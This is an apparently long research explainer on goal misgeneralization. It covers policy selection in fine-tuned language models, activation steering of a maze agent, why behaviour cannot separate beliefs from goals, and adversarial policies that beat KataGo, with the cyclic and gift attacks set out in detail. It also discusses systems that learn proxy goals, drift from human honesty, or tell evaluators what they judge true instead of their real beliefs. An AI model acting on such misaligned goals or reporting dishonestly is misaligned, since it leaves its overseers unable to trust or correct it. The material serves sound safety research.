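It is less clear how much of this result is due to goals alone. The agents often reached neither object within the 200 steps allowed, and on average objects scored lower than the option of reaching nothing. The scores do not distinguish between an agent that does not value an object and one that gets stuck. Brown and Young also used only one kind of network and one training run for each agent.

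### Selecting a policy whole

Researchers can keep a language model's task the same and change only a label. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, did this with easy multiple-choice questions, each marked as belonging to distribution A or distribution B. They wrote sample answers for two characters. Alice answers questions marked A correctly and refuses those marked B, and Bob does the reverse. Both begin each answer with their name. The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model from Google, on an equal mixture of these answers until it was about equally likely to respond as either character.

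They then applied reinforcement learning to questions marked A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical. When the researchers instead trained the mixed model on B, it came to respond as Bob, and its accuracy on A collapsed.

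A short calculation shows why. Let w_i be the share of responses the model gives as character i, and let r_i be the average reward that character earns on the training questions. Suppose that training can change only the shares, and that each share follows from an adjustable score η_i, with higher scores giving larger shares. The scores then change at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i × (r_i − R), where R = Σ w_i r_i

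R is the model's average reward. If Alice and Bob have equal shares, and Alice earns 0.6 on questions marked A while Bob earns 0, R is 0.3. Alice's score then rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in this idealized case, every character that earns less than the maximum eventually loses its whole share. The formula doesn't include how a character behaves on questions outside training, so the model ends up with whatever behaviour the winning character has there.

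In another version of the experiment, instead of refusing its bad questions, each character responded with the letter after the correct one, giving B where the answer was A. Refusing takes no skill, but to do this reliably the model has to work out the correct answer. Training on either label again reduced accuracy on the other, which is harder to explain as a loss of the ability to answer questions marked B.

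The researchers also built a model with three characters, which answered questions marked with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. At first the model mostly responded as the 2024 character. Training on questions marked 2025 shifted 81% of its responses to the 2025 character, and training on questions marked 2026 then shifted 96% to the 2026 character. Accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero throughout. Barzdukas and colleagues take this as a warning for developers who hope to keep a model well behaved by regularly retraining it on recent tasks. But the setup partly guaranteed this result, since none of the three characters answered questions marked 2027 and training had no better one to select.

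The same caution applies to all these experiments, because the researchers installed the bad behaviour themselves and used an explicit label to mark the difference between situations. They present the models as proof that such failures are possible and make no claim about how often they occur. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a language model's behaviour far outside that task, but researchers don't yet know whether this happens by selecting among policies the model already contains.

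### Moving the target inside a network

The evidence so far comes from agents' behavior. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in the 25 squares of the upper right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes towards the corner and occasionally to neither.

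Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. Using three distances in each maze, a simple statistical model predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese made a difference even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to get there. That distance ignores walls, so it should not matter to an agent whose only goal is to reach the cheese quickly. They concluded that the network pursues several goals, and that the surroundings determine which one prevails.

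The network turns an image of a maze into a move by calculating many intermediate numbers, called activations. About halfway through, it has 32,768 of them, arranged in 128 grids. Mini and colleagues noticed that in eleven of the grids the positive numbers marked the position of the cheese. They tested this by replacing the numbers in those grids with numbers from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

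They then set a single activation in one of these grids to a large positive value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It still found its way along the corridors as before, with no further training. In another experiment, the researchers recorded the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted it while the agent moved around. The agent then mostly headed for the corner. An earlier forum post about the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), reports that adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's behaviour somewhat incoherent. Since some interference does disrupt the network, the successful edits must have affected the destination while leaving most of the navigation skill intact.

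The edits controlled the agent only partly. For each square, the researchers measured the agent's average probability of taking each step of the direct route there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this probability averaged 0.647 across all squares when they edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited all eleven grids. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find. The agent was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the upper right corner.

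It is also doubtful that the edit changed the agent's goal. A commenter on the forum post asked why the edited grid should count as part of the agent's motivation, when it might only hold the agent's belief about where the cheese is. A member of the team replied that changing this belief counts as redirecting the agent's motivation. The commenter's interpretation fits the evidence better, since the edited agent behaves much as it would if someone had moved the cheese. In that case the agent is like the delivery robot with the old map, which steers well to the wrong place while still trying to reach the post room. The experiment therefore separates the skill of navigating from the choice of destination, which depends on both a goal and a belief.

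### When better predictions make things worse

Because skill and goal are separable, improving the transition model of an agent like PlaNet can make the agent behave worse if its goal is wrong, as Ngo and colleagues point out. Suppose a delivery robot of this kind is meant to take parcels to the post room. Its reward model gives 1 point for a parcel delivered there but, through an unnoticed error, 3 points for a parcel delivered to the loading bay. The bay is behind a heavy door, and the robot's transition model wrongly predicts that the door will not open. Every plan that goes through the door therefore scores 0, and the robot delivers to the post room. Engineers then improve the transition model so that it correctly predicts that the door will open. The robot now finds a plan worth 3 points and takes every parcel to the loading bay.

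Nobody could have discovered this wrong goal by watching the robot before the upgrade, because the robot's lack of skill hid it. Ngo and colleagues describe a similar problem in a system that has learned to value both honesty and making money. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, the difference may not matter while it knows only a few ways to make money. As it becomes able to find more, it is more likely to find some that meet its standard of honesty but not ours.

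Ngo and colleagues argue that a more capable system might understand its designers' intentions better without adopting them, because training favours whatever earns high reward and is easy for the network to learn. More varied training would remove many proxies, as it did in CoinRun, but some accompany success in almost every task. Acquiring resources, for example, is useful for so many purposes that training might reinforce it whatever the task.

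The argument applies most directly to agents with separate models for prediction and reward, which the CoinRun and maze agents do not have. But Shah and colleagues observed something similar in an agent without such models. It earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left, and it kept learning throughout, with no separate test phase. At first it was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping brought more reward, so its experience did not distinguish chopping sustainably from chopping as fast as possible. Once it could chop well enough, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. In other runs, the researchers set the regrowth rate to zero once the last tree was gone. The agent still cut down every tree, and it could not recover by learning to chop sustainably because none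 grew back.

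## Why behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs, planning and goals

Nobody could tell, just by watching the mouse walk through its maze, whether the researchers had changed its goal or only its belief about where the cheese was. Decision theory explains why. In the standard theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and a state is a way the world might be, such as a bridge being sound or rotten. The expected utility of an action a is

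EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summed over states s

Suppose an agent can cross a bridge or wait. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge holds and −100 if it falls, and waiting is worth 0. The true chance that the bridge holds is 0.8. Crossing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so a sound agent waits.

If we see an agent cross, something has gone wrong, but it could be any of three things.

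| Agent | Believed chance that the bridge holds | Value of a fall | Why it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.95 | −100 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 |
| Reckless | 0.8 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Hasty | 0.8 | −100 | It imagines only three crossings, and the bridge happens to hold in all of them |

The overconfident agent has a false belief and the hasty agent plans badly, so both are capability failures. The reckless agent has the wrong goal.

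Watching for longer helps somewhat. The hasty agent crosses only about half the time, because the bridge holds in all three of its imagined crossings with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. The other two agents always cross. A toll worth 4.2 would separate the overconfident agent, which would still come out 0.3 ahead by crossing, from the reckless agent, which would lose 0.2.

But a planning fault can also be consistent. An agent that considers only the most likely outcome would cross every time. An observer who assumed that this agent plans well would mistake the planning fault for a fault in its goal, concluding that it rates a fall above −40, since only then is crossing worthwhile with a 0.8 chance of crossing safely.

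### Trading beliefs against values

Even if we could rule out bad planning, no number of tolls and prizes would identify the belief. Suppose a fatalistic agent correctly believes the bridge has a 0.8 chance of holding, but cares about what happens to it only a quarter as much as it should if the bridge is rotten, and 1.1875 times as much if the bridge is sound. A successful crossing is then worth 11.875 and a fall −25, so crossing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 11.875 − 0.2 × 25, or 4.5, the same as for the overconfident agent. The toll of 4.2 lowers both totals by the same amount. The two agents would also make the same choices under any other payment that depends on whether the bridge holds.

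The trick works for any beliefs p and q that give every state some probability. If x_s is the result of an action in state s, then

Σ p(s) × u(x_s) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x_s)

The left side describes an agent with beliefs p and values u, and the right side describes one with beliefs q and values u multiplied by p(s)/q(s) in each state. Both agents rank all actions in the same order.

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage gave conditions under which a person's choices can be described as maximizing expected utility, and these conditions seemed to allow only one set of probabilities. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the probabilities are unique only if we assume that a given result is worth the same in every state. Choices cannot confirm this assumption, because the rescaled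 agent also satisfies all of Savage's conditions.

Even the meaning of "worth the same" is unclear, as an example by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane shows. Suppose a dollar will buy one euro if it rains tomorrow and two euros if it stays dry, and someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar if it stays dry. If we assume a dollar is worth the same to them in either weather, they think the probability of rain is 1/2. But they are also indifferent between winning one euro if it rains and two euros if it stays dry, so if we assume instead that a euro is worth the same in either weather, they think the probability is 2/3.

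Ordinary motives can also make behaviour a poor guide to belief. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015), a political expert believes that a certain candidate will win an election but thinks the result would be so disastrous that money would no longer matter to her. She will not bet on the candidate, so anyone who infers her forecast from her bets will get it wrong.

One solution is to find out what the agent would choose if the probabilities were different. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, showed that an agent's beliefs and state-dependent utilities can both be derived if its actual preferences are consistent with its preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. The agent's choices under stipulated probabilities reveal its utilities, which can then be used to infer its beliefs from its actual choices.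 For example, the fatalistic agent would cross once the stipulated chance that the bridge holds reached about 0.68, while the overconfident agent would need about 0.91.

Another solution is to let the agent influence the event. Suppose both agents are going to cross and can first pay for a repair that they know will add one percentage point to the bridge's chance of holding. The repair is worth 0.01 × 110, or 1.1, to the overconfident agent, but only about 0.37 to the fatalistic one. Some decision theorists think that choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent has such influence. Baccelli disputes this, arguing that agents that do not maximize expected utility are less exposed to the problem.

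### Any goal fits any behaviour

The problem gets worse if the agent may plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

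Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward. A delivery robot that takes parcels to the fire exit might therefore value deliveries to the post room, or anywhere else, and have a planner that always leads to the fire exit. Observing the robot in more buildings does not help, since the theorem holds even if the observer already knows what it would do in every situation.

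Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
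- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy. The absurd pairs are nearly that simple, since each is a copy of the policy with a few lines of code added. A sensible account of a person would need more information, such as the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to specify how much of each price was bias and how much was preference, which can't be determined from the prices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, based on an informal argument, that sensible pairs are more complex than absurd ones.

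Their result about reversed goals does not depend on the conjecture. Let −p be the planner that does for any reward function what p would do for its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A robot that wants parcels in the post room and plans well behaves exactly like a robot that wants to keep them out and always chooses the worst plan for doing so. The second description adds only two minus signs, one to the goal and one to the planning, so choosing the simpler description barely helps to decide between them.

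*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post on the paper, compares this with physics, where two theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. The difference is that what we should do about the robot depends on which goal it has, even when both goals predict identical behaviour. If an engineer mistook the perverse robot for a badly wired one and repaired its planner, the robot would competently keep parcels out of the post room.

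The theorem applies only to an observer who knows what the agent does but assumes nothing about how it plans. People often agree about one another's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The paper calls these normative assumptions. The comparison of agents and devices that Langosco and colleagues used also relies on such assumptions. It models agents as heading for their goals apart from some random moves, which rules out a planner that always chooses the worst route.

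### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

An observer who knows an agent's goal and can rely on its planning may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works on its training patients. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level.

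The patients fall into five equally common groups, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. In training, only two of the groups had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. The data therefore don't show how the other three groups would respond at that pressure, so two world models can make the same predictions on all the training data but different predictions about those responses.

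| Share of patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the second drug, under the first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0, even though both have the goal of helping the patients do well and both were optimal in training. The ambiguity lemma described earlier concerned two goals that fit the same training, but here the AIs share a goal and differ in their beliefs.

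Bellot and colleagues calculate how far the AI's beliefs can vary. In the two groups that the data cover, treatment 1 helps everyone and treatment 0 helps only one group, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2. The other three groups make up 0.6 of the patients and could all favour either treatment. The AI could therefore believe that the advantage of treatment 1 is anything from −0.4 (0.2 − 0.6) to 0.8 (0.2 + 0.6). The observer cannot predict the AI's choice because this range includes both negative and positive values.

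The range narrows if the new conditions were common in training or if the AI has also learned the effects of its decisions in other relevant environments. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, the range is −1 to 1 and the training behaviour gives no information.

Each further uncertainty about the AI widens the range. Suppose it may have learned a proxy for health that agrees with the intended measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure shows a patient doing well. The guaranteed range is then −0.64 to 0.82. With no assumption about how the proxy relates to the intended measure, the range is again −1 to 1. Imperfect planning has a similar effect, because the AI may choose the worse of two options when the difference between them is too small for it to detect.

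These are limits on what an observer can prove when any world model that fits the data is allowed, however strange. A particular network, trained in a particular way, will probably have a more ordinary one. But the example shows that an agent with the right goal, perfect planning and a world model that matches its training environment exactly can still choose badly after a shift, because of a belief that nothing in training tested.

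### Whether one axis is enough

Drawing on Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a commenter on Mikulik's note asked why two axes of robustness should be better than one if nobody can divide a policy into a planner and a reward function. The commenter also asked why a classifier that mislabels a picture of a panda has lost a skill, rather than the goal of classifying pandas accurately.

According to the reply, the theorem rules out only the naive method of dividing observed behaviour without further assumptions. We usually have more information than behaviour alone. People can often tell whether someone has failed through incompetence, and experimenters can retrain a system or change its prompt to see what happens. On this view, the distinction matters because capability failures may disappear as systems grow, while goal failures may get worse.

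I think this answer is right, but it changes what the two axes measure. They describe how a system's behaviour would change if someone altered one part of it, which we can't determine from a record of what it did. A diagnosis is useful when it predicts which alteration would help. The firm with the stuck robot can't learn from a single measure of robustness whether better sensors would help.

Rohin Shah raised a different doubt in response to Hubinger's 2020 vocabulary. Shah expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, without a clear divide between the two kinds of robustness, so he preferred a less sharp distinction. Some later evidence fits this view. The CoinRun agents' goal improved gradually as more training levels had a randomly placed coin, much as a skill improves with practice. But more practice on the original levels would have made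 the agents better at dodging enemies without training them to prefer the coin. The two kinds of failure can therefore both decrease gradually and still need different training.

### Four tests on the bridge

Besides watching an agent, experimenters can change one part of its situation and observe the result. In the correction test, they give the agent the true facts and see whether the bad behaviour stops. In other tests, they give it more time to plan, change the stakes or read its predictions from its internals. In the table, the correction is a message that the bridge has a 0.8 chance of holding. Extra planning time lets the hasty agent imagine 100 crossings instead of three, and adding a fragile cargo raises the stakes by making a fall worse by 50.

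| Agent | Told the true chance | More planning time | Fragile cargo | Chance read from inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Waits | Crosses | Crosses | 0.95 |
| Reckless | Crosses | Crosses | Waits | 0.8 |
| Hasty | Crosses half the time | Almost always waits | Crosses half the time | 0.8 |
| Fatalistic | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses | 0.8 |

Each agent gives a different set of results. The correction test separates the overconfident agent from the fatalistic one, which no change in the stakes could do. It turns a hypothetical question from decision theory into an experiment. An experimenter can often run it on a program by changing the program's input, whereas people cannot adopt a new belief just because an economist asks them to.

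The correction test also gives a sensible result for the delivery robot with the old map. If someone updates the map and the robot starts delivering to the post room, a false belief caused the error. A robot that wants to reach the end of the corridor would still go to the fire exit, even with the new map.

However, the test assumes that the agent believes the correction. If the overconfident agent dismisses the message, it will keep crossing and look reckless, like the referee who ignored accurate linesmen. The test also assumes that the message changes only the belief. An agent might take a warning about the bridge as a sign that someone is watching or wants it to wait, and stop for that reason without any improvement in its values. The correction must also be accurate, because an agent with the wrong goal still acts on what it believes. The reckless agent would wait if it believed that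 the chance was below 2/3, so an experimenter who exaggerated the danger could stop it and wrongly conclude that it had only been misinformed.

Extra planning time helps the hasty agent because its mistakes come from too few samples. With 100 imagined crossings, it would go ahead only if the bridge fell in nine or fewer, which happens about once in 430 attempts. More time would not help an agent that always ignores unlikely outcomes. An improvement also doesn't show that the goal is right, since a planner with more time might find better ways to achieve a wrong goal. The test is hard to apply to a network that chooses its moves in a single pass, because it has no search for the experimenter to extend.

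A test that changes the stakes works only if the agent values the new stakes as the experimenter does, in every state. The fatalistic agent does not, so it looks overconfident. Other kinds of state-dependence are easier to detect. Baccelli discusses a Mr Smith whose wife has an even chance of surviving an operation. If she dies, he will become much more cautious about money. He can bet either that the operation fails or on an event with a probability of 1 in 10 that occurs only if she survives. Suppose money x is worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies. With a prize of 100, he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, which has an expected value of 10 against 5 for the operation's failure. With a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on the operation's failure, which has an expected value of 1.5 against 0.9. His beliefs are the same in both cases, so the reversal is evidence that his values depend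 on whether she survives.

An agent's predictions are easiest to read from its internals when it has a separate model for making them, as PlaNet does. In other networks, researchers have to find the numbers that represent the prediction and then show that the agent acts on them. The CoinRun agent illustrates why the second step is needed, because its actor did not pursue what its critic assigned the highest value.

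Without separate evidence from inside a system, its report of its own beliefs is more behaviour to interpret. Economists have traditionally preferred to infer people's beliefs from bets, partly to make sure that these are the beliefs people act on. Like the model trained on an engineer's verdicts about code, an AI system rewarded for answers that people judge to be true may learn to predict their judgement instead of reporting what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest answers are likely.

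## How the cyclic attack defeats KataGo

KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. It has separate outputs for suggesting moves and predicting the result, and its search uses both. When it loses a game it should have won, researchers can look up what result it predicted at each move and how much it searched. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that beats KataGo almost every time by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring.

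### Capture, life and death

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

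A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning the opponent can never capture it. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group is dead if it cannot avoid capture, even though its stones may stay on the board for a long time. When two opposing groups trap each other and neither has two eyes, each player races to fill the other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually survives.

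Under the rules in these experiments, players score one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White gets another 6.5 points for moving second. If White captures a group of 40 stones, those 40 points go from Black to White and the margin changes by about 80, which can reverse a game that Black was winning easily.

### How KataGo chooses a move

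David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. The network can play from the policy alone. When it played this way, the 2022 version that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player.

KataGo normally also searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time, and each addition counts as a visit. To decide where to add the next position, it starts from the current one and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

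score = average value + α × policy × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

The average value is the mean of the value estimates for all the positions examined after that move. N is the number of positions examined from the current one onwards, n is the number examined after the move in question, and α is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy output recommends and the search has not yet explored much. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same method to look for the replies that are worst for KataGo. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move it explored most.

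Suppose α is 1 and N is 101, so the square root is 10. Move A has an average value of 0.98, a policy probability of 0.9 and 90 positions examined, so its score is 0.98 + 9/91, or about 1.08. Move B has an average value of 0.95, a policy probability of 0.05 and 4 positions examined, so its score is 0.95 + 0.5/5, or 1.05. The search keeps exploring A because its score is higher. If it found enough bad positions after A to lower the average value to 0.90, A's score would fall to about 1.00 and the search would switch to B. But this correction depends on the network's value estimates. If the network rates lost positions after A as winning, A's average value stays high and the search keeps returning to it.

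KataGo learned by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network's policy output to match the moves the search preferred, and its value estimate to predict who won. A better network improved the search, which then provided better moves to learn from. However, the network learned mostly about the kinds of position that arose when it played itself.

### An opponent trained on one program

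Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, an opponent trained only to beat one particular system. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats, and learned only from its own moves in those games. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

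The adversary began as a random network. It would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo and learned little, so the researchers first trained it against an early version of KataGo without search. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and eventually to the latest version with more and more search. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After they blocked this with a hand-written rule and repeated the training, the new adversary found the cyclic attack. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

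This adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked at about beginner level. Its search predicted that these human opponents would reply as KataGo would, which may have made it lose some games, though Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

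The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and even weak humans beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training rewarded the adversary only for beating KataGo, so it did not need to learn sound play that works against other opponents. It gives up most of the board to set up a kind of position that KataGo misjudges, but a human beginner takes the points and avoids the trap.

### A game move by move

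In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary played White. White's opening was so weak that KataGo's value estimate passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board that any strong player would consider dead. Elsewhere, White played close to the edges and left the centre to Black.

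From move 74, White used these apparently dead stones as bait. Black surrounded them, and over the next hundred moves or so, Black's surrounding stones joined into a ring while White built a wall around the outside. Black's ring was now between White's inner group and White's wall, cut off from Black's other groups and running out of liberties.

Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and would then have won by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and White's move 189 made the capture inevitable. The game continued for another 109 moves, but Black could not recover.

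In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games, it swings wildly between high and low before staying low. The adversary's estimate changes much more slowly and is less extreme.

Wang and colleagues measured these errors with a standard penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability that KataGo assigned to the actual result. A player that gives itself a 99% chance of winning and then loses gets a penalty of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, compared with 0.69 for predicting even odds. In the games KataGo lost, the penalty was unusually high for most of the game and fell close to the level of ordinary self-play only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

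### How much search helps

KataGo does better against the cyclic attack when it searches more. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games, the last two figures could each be off by more than ten percentage points, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The fall from 97.3% is less likely to be. Even so, KataGo at 4,096 visits was already much stronger than the best humans, and at 10 million visits it would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

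To see why search helps only partly, the expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With the 1,600 visits it had used in the games, KataGo selected a losing move in all ten positions, but with 500,000 visits it selected a winning move in eight. The search can detect the mistake if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions where the capture is so close that the value estimate is right.

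The adversary seems to have learned to make this harder. In a sample of 25 wins against KataGo with less search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 wins by the fully trained adversary against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Each extra move greatly increases the number of continuations the search may need to examine. The researchers also gave KataGo 1 billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it still chose a losing move every time.

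### The ring inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the misjudgement by comparing pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone completes or breaks the ring. The change affects the score by at most one point and does not affect which groups are alive or which moves are best, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

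The network has about 40 layers, each with 256 channels, which are grids of numbers with one entry per board point. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board depending on whether the ring was complete. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared how the original network and a later version trained on cyclic positions processed the same cyclic position. As a check, the researchers made a small change to a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed no unusual difference.

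The channels therefore respond to rings, but the error may not begin there. The original and retrained networks started to diverge sharply around layer 21, so layer 26 may only show the effect of something that happens earlier. The evidence is also weaker than in the maze experiments, where Mini and colleagues redirected the agent by changing individual activations. Wang and colleagues only compared activations, and proposed intervening on these channels in future work.

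### Other programs and human players

The adversary also won games against programs it had never trained against, beating Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142, even though its search predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on KGS at the time, and also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. Pelrine later beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the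 other programs that have lost to cyclic attacks. Because people can learn the exploit and use it against several programs, it is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one network.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and it won none of 400 games when KataGo searched. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

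In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more training on cyclic positions, or either of two other defences, would stop newly trained adversaries. They attacked KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on such positions for 12 and 17 months.

The researchers' second defence was an arms race in nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. Their third defence was a new Go program built around a vision transformer. KataGo and most similar programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might be better at recognizing a large ring.

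| Defence | New attack | Program's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 4,096 | 59% |
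| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against at least one new attack, though the defences made attacks harder. For example, the separately trained adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds also weakened the network's ordinary play. The final network lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

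In each of the nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had already met, usually by a wide margin with even a little search. But it remained vulnerable to the next adversary, which changed the ring's size, its location or the group inside it. To a human, these variations are subtle and no harder to defend against. An amateur can stop all the main cyclic attacks by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties.

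The transformer program trained for much less time than KataGo and needed far more search to reach a similar level. At 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it still beat the transformer program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. With further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

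### The gift attack

One of the new adversaries learned to win without a ring. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article about the project, explains that this method depends on Go's superko rule. The rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position, which prevents players from capturing and recapturing endlessly.

In the example, the adversary plays Black and KataGo plays White. KataGo places a stone that lets Black capture two white stones at once, and Black does. KataGo would then choose to recapture, but the superko rule forbids it because the move would recreate an earlier position. This gives Black time to secure a key point, which revives a dead black group and reverses who is winning.

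KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule currently forbids. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. A likely explanation is that similar shapes are common in ordinary games, where the superko rule almost never affects the result, so the network did not learn that the rule matters here. The trap is only a few moves deep, and the attack works much less well when KataGo searches more.

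### Possible causes

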